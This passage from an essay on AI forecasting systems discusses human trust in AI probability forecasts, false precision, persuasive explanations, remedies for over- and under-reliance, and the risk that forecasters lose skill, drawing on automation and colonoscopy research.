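### Whether trust follows reliability

In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) came close to running the reliability test on probability forecasts. They showed 150 people forecasts of rain and 175 people forecasts of whether borrowers would repay a loan. Each person saw 20 forecasts from one version of a model, learned the outcome after each, and rated how much they trusted the model. Calibrating the rain model had reduced the average gap between its stated probabilities and actual frequencies from about 9 percentage points to less than 1.

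People trusted the calibrated version and the somewhat overconfident version about equally, and their decisions followed the two sets of forecasts about equally closely. They gave lower trust ratings only to a version whose forecasts were unrelated to the outcomes.

Users can hardly be blamed for failing to notice that a model is overconfident. Suppose it rains on 71% of the days when a model gives an 80% chance of rain. Over 20 such forecasts, a user would expect 16 wet days and get about 14, a difference that could easily be chance. The user would need a much longer record to detect the overconfidence.

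People are also poor at telling good advice from bad in individual cases. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI gave correct advice in 75% of trials. People overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so they rejected 28% of the correct advice and still followed most of the wrong advice, rejecting only 39% of it. They were right in at most about 64% of trials (75 − 20.8 + 9.7), compared with 75% if they had always followed the AI.

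### Algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion

Some studies have found that people prefer advice from machines (algorithm appreciation), while others have found that people avoid it (algorithm aversion). The main difference between the studies is whether participants had seen the machine make mistakes.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked people to make an estimate, showed them all the same advice, and let them revise. When 202 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, those who thought the advice came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way towards it, while those who thought it came from other people moved 30%. For forecasts of songs' chart positions, the figures were 37% and 21%. None of these people had seen how accurate the advice was.

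In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to predict how well business students had done or how many airline passengers each US state had, then choose whether a statistical model's predictions or a person's would determine their bonus. Some participants saw a track record before choosing. Those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even though the model had outperformed the person for 83% of the participants who saw both. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing a person make larger mistakes did not consistently reduce confidence in that person.

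People also favour their own judgement over other people's. When Logg and colleagues ran the airline task without showing participants any results, 88% chose the model over another participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves.

Expertise can strengthen people's preference for their own judgment. Logg and colleagues gave 301 online workers and 70 US national security professionals advice on three probability questions, including whether Britain would formally start leaving the EU by July 2017. The professionals gave little weight to any advice, and when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the online workers'. This is weak evidence about accuracy, because there were only three questions and the advice on one of them pointed the wrong way, but it is a reason for caution at institutions that expect their experts to catch the machine's errors.

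*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) found that people's forecasts were more accurate on average after they saw advice and revised them. They gave a company's AI 65% of the weight (confidence interval 42% to 79%). When they also saw a personal AI's advice, they gave the company's AI 37% and the personal AI 28%, so the total was still 65%. Keeping the total the same is sensible if the two AIs make similar mistakes. By another measure, people gave a human expert about as much weight as the personal AI, so there was little sign that they preferred machines.

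Users could therefore react either way to the same AI forecaster. A user who remembers the missed Millennium Problem forecast may trust AI forecasters too little. With a question about 2040, users will see no mistakes for many years, so their early enthusiasm for the forecast could last.

### What separates 7% from 9%

False precision means stating a number more exactly than the method behind it can support. Alexander expects people to accept precise numbers more readily from machines than from humans. When a human forecaster gives a candidate an 11% chance of winning, people often object that nobody could know that, but Alexander predicts that if an AI gives the same number, "people will eat it up."

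Weak evidence is enough to justify raising a forecast from 7% to 9%. A new fact need only be 1.3 times as likely to turn up if the event is going to happen as if it isn't. Raising a forecast from 1% to 3% is also a two-point change, but that ratio would have to be about three. Checking whether events forecast at 7% happen 7% or 9% of the time would take about 1,400 resolved questions.

The difference between 7% and 9% can still matter. An insurer covering a $1 million loss would charge at least $70,000 at a 7% probability and $90,000 at 9%. Rounding both to 10% would lose whatever information the forecaster had about the difference, so it is better to keep the original number and report how much it varies.

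Asking an AI forecaster the same question again can change its forecast by more than two points. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, ten runs of GPT-5.1 had a variance of 0.010, or a standard deviation of 0.10, so a single run typically differed from the average by about 10 percentage points. If a product averaged ten such runs, its answer would still vary by about 3 points from one query to the next. The variation is probably smaller for unlikely events, since a forecast of 7% cannot fall by more than 7 points.

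Wording is another source of variation. Alexander asked about halving the rate of colds, and "rate" could mean the total number of colds or the number of people who catch one in a given year. Running each version five times would cost $80 at the price Alexander paid. The following results are invented.

| Meaning of the question | Five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Half as many colds in total | 5%, 6%, 7%, 8%, 11% | 7% |
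| Half as many people catching a cold | 2%, 3%, 3%, 4%, 6% | 3% |

An honest report would be "about 7% for total colds (reruns from 5% to 11%), or about 3% for people catching one (2% to 6%)". These ranges show how much the system's answers vary, but the true chance could lie outside them if every run has the same error. There seem to be no published figures on how much FutureSearch's or Preseen's answers vary between runs or wordings.

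### Three forecasts about the common cold

Alexander got forecasts of 7% from FutureSearch and 8.8% from Preseen on whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. He also asked a human superforecaster, who said 5% to 10%, depending on how one read an ambiguity in the question. Preseen gave its estimate to a tenth of a percentage point, even though the ambiguity moved the superforecaster's estimate by up to five points.

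The agreement makes it less likely that either AI answer was a fluke of one run, but it is much weaker evidence that 7% or 8.8% is right. If the two systems' avoidable errors have a correlation of 0.5, close to the rough estimate for the older models that Spiro tested, the two forecasts together carry about as much information as 1.3 independent forecasts. Nobody has published the correlation for these two products.

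Forecasts of unlikely events also look close together because they are all near zero. When Alexander asked about a US–China treaty to slow AI, the answers of 1% and 2.2% differed by only 1.2 percentage points, but one was more than twice the other. That ratio might matter to a charity deciding whether to fund a project.

FutureSearch's explanation shows how sensitive its number is to small changes in assumptions. It lists four requirements that must all be met: overcoming the biology of more than 200 viruses, bringing products to market in time, persuading people to use them, and measuring the result. If each has a 50% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of meeting all four is about 6%. At 40% each it is under 3%, and at 60% each it is 13%. Few people could say with confidence whether the chance of meeting such a requirement is 50% or 60%.

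According to the explanation, halving colds would be extraordinarily hard "without transformative AI acceleration", but it is unclear how much the 7% allows for such acceleration. Suppose the 7% assumes none, and a reader thinks there is a 30% chance of it and a 30% chance of halving colds if it happens. The reader's forecast would then be 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 7%, or about 14%. If Preseen made the same assumption, the two systems' forecasts would agree, but both would be too low by the reader's estimate.

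The human forecast is probably more independent, though it is only one person's view and people read many of the same sources. All three forecasts support the modest conclusion that the project is unlikely to succeed but not hopeless.

### Explanations and long lists of sources

The 212 sources behind FutureSearch's answer about colds amount to fewer than 212 separate pieces of evidence, because web pages often repeat one another. A long list and a fluent explanation can still be reassuring.

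In some experiments, AI explanations made people more confident without making them more accurate. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a study by Steyvers and colleagues in which 301 people read language models' answers. Longer explanations raised their confidence but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered a question, saw an AI's answer, and then saw its explanation. The explanation raised their average confidence rating from 3.61 to 3.81, while their accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8%.

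Explanations don't always increase trust. Nizri and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which explanations had no noticeable effect on how well people's trust matched the model's performance. Explanations can also expose errors. Some participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treated logical fallacies in an explanation as a sign that the system's decision was unreliable.

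The best evidence on forecasting comes from explanations that people wrote. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied a US government forecasting tournament held between 2011 and 2015. Other forecasters had rated 5,190 of the explanations for usefulness without seeing the probabilities. The ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with a measure of length, but only 0.07 with the accuracy of the forecast. Luck in the outcomes keeps any correlation with accuracy low, but a language model that scored the same explanations for 60 patterns of reasoning, such as using base rates, reached 0.23. The model was better at spotting weak forecasts than at picking out the best ones.

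Explanation length was more informative about the forecaster than about any one forecast. In a related analysis, people who wrote more tended to be more accurate over a season (correlation 0.30), perhaps because they worked harder. Length can't serve as a clue when an AI system writes long explanations for every forecast. Signs of good reasoning may also be less informative in AI explanations, since developers can prompt a model to mention base rates and the status quo every time. Karvetski and colleagues' method would need testing on AI-written explanations before anyone used it to screen them.

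The best predictor of a forecaster's accuracy was accuracy in the previous season, with a correlation of 0.70. Users choosing between AI forecasters should probably spend more time checking their track records than reading their prose.

### Evidence for the remedies

Showing a range instead of a single number is an obvious remedy for false precision, but there appears to be no direct test of whether it helps people use AI forecasts better. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people respond to AI recommendations, leaves the comparison of calibrated probabilities and confidence intervals to future work. A range reflects the system's variation better, but it could also let users pick whichever end suits them. For example, an official who must act when a probability exceeds 5% could treat a forecast of "3% to 8%" as permission not to act.

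Nizri and colleagues tested the opposite approach, changing the number to suit the reader. People tend to treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. By the formula in their paper, a stated 7% affects decisions as if it were about 13%, an error much bigger than the gap between FutureSearch and Preseen. They adjusted the calibrated probabilities to cancel this effect, and people's decisions then followed the forecasts more closely. But the adjusted number is no longer the system's real estimate, so anyone who used it to set an insurance price would get the price wrong. The study measured how closely people followed the model, not whether they made better decisions.

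Displaying a track record has had mixed results. Nizri and colleagues cite a study in which people's trust changed appropriately with experience, growing as they used systems that were at least 70% accurate and falling with less accurate ones. But Dietvorst and colleagues found that seeing a model's mistakes led people to choose a worse forecaster. This may be especially likely with probability forecasts, because users can easily mistake a correct 20% forecast for an error when the event happens. Showing how often events given a 20% chance happened, beside a human forecaster's record on the same questions, might help, but this also needs testing.

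Training can reduce commission errors. In a second experiment, Skitka divided 144 students into crews of one or two and again gave them an imperfect aid. On average, crews with ordinary instructions followed 3.84 of the aid's six wrong directions, while crews taught about commission and omission errors followed 2.59. Telling crews that they must check every direction, showing the word "Verify" on the screen and adding a second crew member made no reliable difference. None of these measures reduced omission errors, so an organisation can't assume that a second reader will notice a crisis the AI forecaster left out.

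Asking people for their own forecast first protects their independent judgement, which helps when the AI is wrong, but it can also make them reluctant to change their forecast when the AI is right. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance*, each extra point of initial confidence was associated with 42% lower odds of participants switching to the AI's answer when it conflicted with their own.

### When people override good forecasts

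People may lose more accuracy by rejecting good AI advice than by deferring to bad advice. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues used to study AI advice, the AI's advice correctly contradicted people's answers in 21% of cases and wrongly contradicted them in 13%. People switched to the AI's answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and about 20% of those where it was wrong. They gained about 7 percentage points of accuracy from good advice and lost about 3 from bad advice, but missed another 14 by rejecting advice that was right. Always switching would have gained 21 points and lost 13, for a larger net gain.

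Those datasets didn't cover world events, so the results may differ for forecasting. In Ming's pilot, the people who largely took a language model's answer did better than people without AI. Even the deliberately overconfident assistant in Schoenegger and colleagues' trial improved individual forecasts. A person with no special knowledge will usually do better by following a forecaster with a good record on similar questions than by adjusting its forecasts on instinct.

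*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. An organisation could let staff move an AI forecast by up to five percentage points and require a written reason for larger changes. This would prevent most harmful overrides. A port engineer who knows the cranes are failing could still raise a 3% forecast to 40% by explaining why.

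The organisation can then score both versions of the forecasts that staff changed, to see whether the overrides help.

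## Loss of human forecasting skill

Staff can improve on an AI forecast only if they can still make forecasts themselves. Deskilling is the loss of a human ability through lack of practice after a machine takes over the task. An analyst who has copied AI forecasts for five years may no longer be able to make a good forecast alone, and an analyst who has used AI from the start may never have learned how.

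### What forecasters practise

Suppose a port manager wants to know whether dockworkers will strike before June. The manager first needs a base rate, which is 15% if 3 of the last 20 contract negotiations led to a strike. Then a report appears that the union is planning a strike vote. If such a report is three times as likely before a strike as otherwise, the forecast should rise to about 35%. If there is an even chance that someone made the report up, the forecast should be about 25%. The manager also has to write a question that somebody can answer later, for instance by deciding whether a one-day walkout at one terminal counts as a strike.

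People can forecast badly for years unless they find out how their forecasts turned out. Suppose an analyst is right only 75% of the time when claiming to be 90% sure. Over 100 such forecasts, the analyst would expect 10 misses and get about 25, which is hard to overlook. If an AI takes over 95 of those questions, the analyst makes only five forecasts and has a 63% chance of seeing no more than one miss. A well-calibrated analyst would have a 92% chance of the same result, so the analyst can learn very little from five forecasts.

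Weather forecasters soon find out whether it rained, and they seem to be particularly well calibrated. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* mentions them as an example of how feedback affects overconfidence. The experts in Tetlock's early research, who barely beat chance, lacked both practice and timely, unambiguous feedback, according to *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017). In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015), 743 people forecast 199 events, and the best forecasters treated forecasting as a skill that needs deliberate practice, though people who are already good at forecasting may also be keener to practise it.

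Experience alone may not improve forecasting much. In the US government's forecasting tournament of 2011 to 2015, researchers randomly assigned some people to a training course that took less than an hour, and those people scored 6% to 12% better than untrained forecasters. Taking part in an earlier year made no significant difference. The returning forecasters had chosen to come back, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of practice, but the results suggest that a short course might restore some of a lapsed forecaster's skill.

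### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, made the classic argument about deskilling. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist, was writing mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Her argument has four premises:

1. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate. They leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails.
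2. Skills fade when people don't use them. Knowledge becomes harder to recall, and people gain this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing the results.
3. Automation removes the routine work that used to give operators their practice.
4. When an operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong, so the job demands more skill than usual.

Operators therefore have the least practice at the hardest part of the job. A more reliable machine makes this worse because people take over less often, so Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training. She was also concerned that later generations of supervisors would lack the experience of running plants by hand, which the people supervising automated plants at the time had.

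Technology has become faster and more reliable, but *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that the same problems remained three decades later.

For forecasting, the third premise is the easiest to avoid. Analysts can safely practice by making their own forecasts before looking at the AI's, whereas letting trainees run a nuclear reactor by hand for practice would be dangerous. The second premise is plausible, but nobody knows how fast forecasting skill fades.

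### Who could take over from an AI forecaster

Outages of AI forecasters are fairly easy to handle, except for automated traders and others who need a forecast immediately. Someone forecasting an election three months away can usually wait a week or use another vendor's system, whereas a pilot may have only seconds to take over from an autopilot.

An AI forecaster's errors can be hard to notice. Bainbridge argued that automatic systems should fail obviously, but an AI forecaster that has read a false news story still returns an ordinary-looking number with a page of reasons. Monitoring is also difficult if an organisation bought the system because it forecasts better than the staff, who therefore have no reliable way to tell which forecasts to reject. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task".

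People can still correct part of a forecast when they know something the AI has missed. A port engineer can report a failing crane, and a company's lawyer can recognise an invented lawsuit. De Neufville says that AI agents can't read some web pages that people can, and sometimes miss connections that other forecasters would make. Correcting these mistakes takes knowledge of the subject and enough forecasting skill to judge how much to change the forecast.

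Having people take over all forecasting from AI is less realistic. De Neufville estimates that a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. At that rate, a person working a 40-hour week could produce about one forecast for every 80 that a single AI agent could produce in the same time.

The damage from deskilling depends on which questions people still have to answer. Suppose an AI takes over 95% of an organisation's questions and improves the Brier score on them from 0.15 to 0.12. The staff keep the other 5%, and lack of practice worsens their score from 0.18 to 0.22. The AI lowers the organisation's average score by 0.0285, while deskilling raises it by 0.002. The organisation is better off unless errors on the staff's questions are more than about 14 times as harmful as errors on the AI's. That could be true if the staff forecast whether a war will start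 while the AI forecasts monthly sales.

### Doctors working without their AI

There appears to be no study of whether forecasters lose skill after relying on AI. The closest evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI software can mark possible growths on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. It compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with 648 that the same doctors did without the software in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence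 interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex changed the result little.

The study wasn't a randomised test of deskilling, and different patients or busier doctors could explain part of the decline. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did nearly twice as many colonoscopies as before. Even with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before the AI was introduced, although that difference could be due to chance.

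The doctors are also very unlikely to have forgotten how to do a colonoscopy, because they had an average of almost 28 years' experience and were still doing hundreds of unaided examinations between them. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that getting used to the AI left doctors less motivated and focused when it was off. That would be a serious problem, but a different one from losing skill through lack of practice.

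Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so the Norwegian percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

| Doctors | Unaided detection before AI | Unaided detection later | When the later test took place |
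|---|---|---|---|
| 19 experienced (Budzyń and colleagues) | 28.4% | 22.4% | While they used AI on other days |
| 6 experienced (Pedersen and colleagues) | 28.3% | 27.2% | After the AI was gone |
| 7 less experienced (Pedersen and colleagues) | 31.9% | 36.3% | After the AI was gone |

Neither Norwegian change was statistically significant. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. But the confidence interval for their experienced doctors includes a drop of about 5 percentage points. The less experienced doctors also had many months to improve through ordinary practice, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

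A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), compared 4,712 matched patients at one centre over three years and found no decline in unaided detection. Ordinary learning is a problem for this comparison too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

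Colonoscopy also differs from forecasting in ways that could make the loss of skill either less or more severe among forecasters. Doctors have to spot growths on a moving image within minutes, so a lapse in attention does more harm than it would to a forecaster with days to think. But the doctors in Poland and Japan still performed some colonoscopies without AI, while an analyst whose employer uses AI for everything may get no practice at all.

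### Pilots and weather forecasters

The cockpit experiments on automation bias tested whether people checked a computer aid, not whether they had lost skill. In a 2014 study that came closer to testing skill loss, the psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. This is a reason for concern because forecasting is entirely mental work, but the study didn't compare the pilots' performance with how they had flown earlier in their careers.

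Relying on a machine can also stop people from learning in the first place. Berger and colleagues cite studies in which people who navigated with GPS learned their surroundings more slowly and less accurately.

Weather forecasters are still well calibrated after decades of using computer models, but they make their forecasts with the models' output in front of them, so their calibration doesn't show how well they would forecast without it. A weather service could test this by having forecasters make some practice forecasts from raw observations alone.

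### What else would disappear

When people stop forecasting, they also stop producing the human scores used to judge AI. ForecastBench still relies on superforecasts from 2024, and Harford quotes its statement that the comparison "grows less reliable over time". New comparisons need skilled forecasters, and tournaments find them by testing large numbers of amateurs. If one entrant in 50 is exceptional, shrinking a tournament from 5,000 entrants to 500 cuts the number of exceptional forecasters it finds from about 100 to about ten.

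A decline in human skill would also make AI look better than it is. If an AI forecaster's Brier score stays at 0.12 while professionals' scores worsen from 0.12 to 0.14, the AI will seem to have improved when it has not. Scoring the AI only against outcomes avoids this problem, but then its score can improve just because the questions got easier. Market prices could provide another standard, but a less useful one as AI systems do more of the trading.

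Aggregates would also lose a source of independent judgement, besides any loss of variety among the people who still forecast. Suppose an AI forecaster and a human crowd each have an error variance of 0.01 and their errors are uncorrelated. The best combination of the two has an error variance of 0.005. If deskilling doubles the crowd's error variance, the combination's rises to about 0.0067, still much lower than the AI's alone. An organisation would therefore lose more accuracy by dropping the crowd than it would from the crowd's decline in skill.

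Harford argues that forecasts are often valuable because of the work that goes into them. He compares using an AI forecaster to having a language model write an essay, which may be excellent but lets the user skip the thinking that drafting requires. A scenario-planning exercise is similarly useful because it gets experts and decision-makers to consider possible futures together. For example, a port manager who has to estimate the chance of a strike may discover that nobody knows when the union's contract expires. An AI forecaster might report the date, but the manager may not read far enough to see it.

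Forecasting may also make people less politically extreme. The psychologists Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Hal Arkes recruited people for a forecasting tournament and randomly assigned some to a control group that made no forecasts. Good Judgment says the tournament lasted two years and covered events in the United States. Harford (2018), in *Why good forecasters become better people*, reports that the forecasters ended with more moderate views on a range of policies and were less inclined to see the other side as full of extremists.

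One possible reason is that forecasters have to replace slogans with probabilities. The abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2018) gives the example of claims that Trump would either start "a ruinous trade war" or rescue American factory workers. Harford writes that forecasters soon discover gaps in their knowledge and have to consider how they might be wrong.

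The random assignment makes this better evidence than a survey of existing forecasters would be. But participants reported their own attitudes, and Good Judgment describes the result as applying to those who "actively engaged". If the analysis left out people who lost interest, the remaining forecasters may have been more open-minded to begin with. Harford points out that moderate views aren't necessarily more accurate. Because few people spend months in a tournament, replacing human forecasters with AI would probably have little effect on polarisation across a country. The effect could be larger inside a ministry whose officials are deeply divided.

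### Reasons to worry less

Tetlock has called it "strange" to put so much effort into improving human probability judgement when AI may soon match or beat the best human forecasters. Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting?* (2026) reports this remark and a reply from Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, who wants researchers to start with the questions policymakers care about. De Neufville similarly thinks the main difficulty may now be working out how to use accurate forecasts. Decision-makers need to know why something is likely and what would change that likelihood, and an AI system can answer dozens of these follow-up questions.

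Human skill could move from producing probabilities to choosing and wording questions. Staff who use an AI forecaster every day would get plenty of practice at this, but they may find it hard to learn which questions are useful if they have never answered one themselves. A forecaster who has lost points because a strike ended an hour before the deadline is likely to write more careful resolution criteria.

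AI could also train people faster than ordinary experience does. An analyst could spend an afternoon forecasting fifty past events, using only news from the time, and see the score after each one. This would work like the simulators Bainbridge recommended for plant operators, as long as the analyst didn't remember the outcomes. In the cancer-diagnosis experiment *Tool and Trainer?*, people who had used AI on earlier cases did better on later, unaided cases than people who had never had AI help.

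Berger and colleagues cite early studies of AI in education in which students learned less because they relied on it too heavily, and others in which people benefited from using it occasionally or from trying to find a solution before using it. Asking analysts for their own forecast before showing them the AI's might therefore preserve their skill as well as their independence.

Many institutions also have little skill to lose. In *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions?*, Mellers and Horowitz describe how intelligence analysts react to whichever mistake drew the latest criticism. Analysts became quicker to see threats after missing the attacks of 11 September 2001, then slower after wrongly reporting weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Tetlock adds that experts favour phrases such as "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from 20% to 80%. An organisation that has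 always worked this way would probably gain more from AI forecasts than it could lose through deskilling. Deskilling is a greater danger for weather services, professional forecasting teams and the few agencies that already score their forecasts.

### How to test for deskilling

A good test of whether relying on AI weakens forecasting skill would follow the same people for at least a year. Researchers could randomly assign forecasters to work without AI, to use it freely, or to make their own forecast before seeing the AI's. Every three months, all three groups would answer the same new questions under supervision and without AI. Because the groups would be scored on the same outcomes, luck in how events turned out wouldn't favour one group.

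The Brier score on these unaided forecasts would be the main measure, but the researchers should also test each skill separately, because people might lose some and keep others. The researchers could ask people to choose a base rate, revise a forecast after reading new evidence, pick out a fabricated report, and write a question that two strangers would resolve the same way.

The study would need to be fairly large. If people's average scores have a standard deviation of 0.04, detecting a difference of 0.02 between two groups takes about 63 people in each, and detecting 0.01 takes about 250. Testing people before the study starts would reduce the number needed. Keeping one group away from chatbots for a year would probably be harder than recruiting that group.

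At the end, the researchers could take the AI away from everyone and test them again over several months. If the groups' scores soon converged, people would have become careless or rusty but not lost much lasting ability. Pedersen and colleagues explain the Polish result this way. The study should also include beginners, since experienced forecasters may rely on old skills for years while newcomers never develop them.
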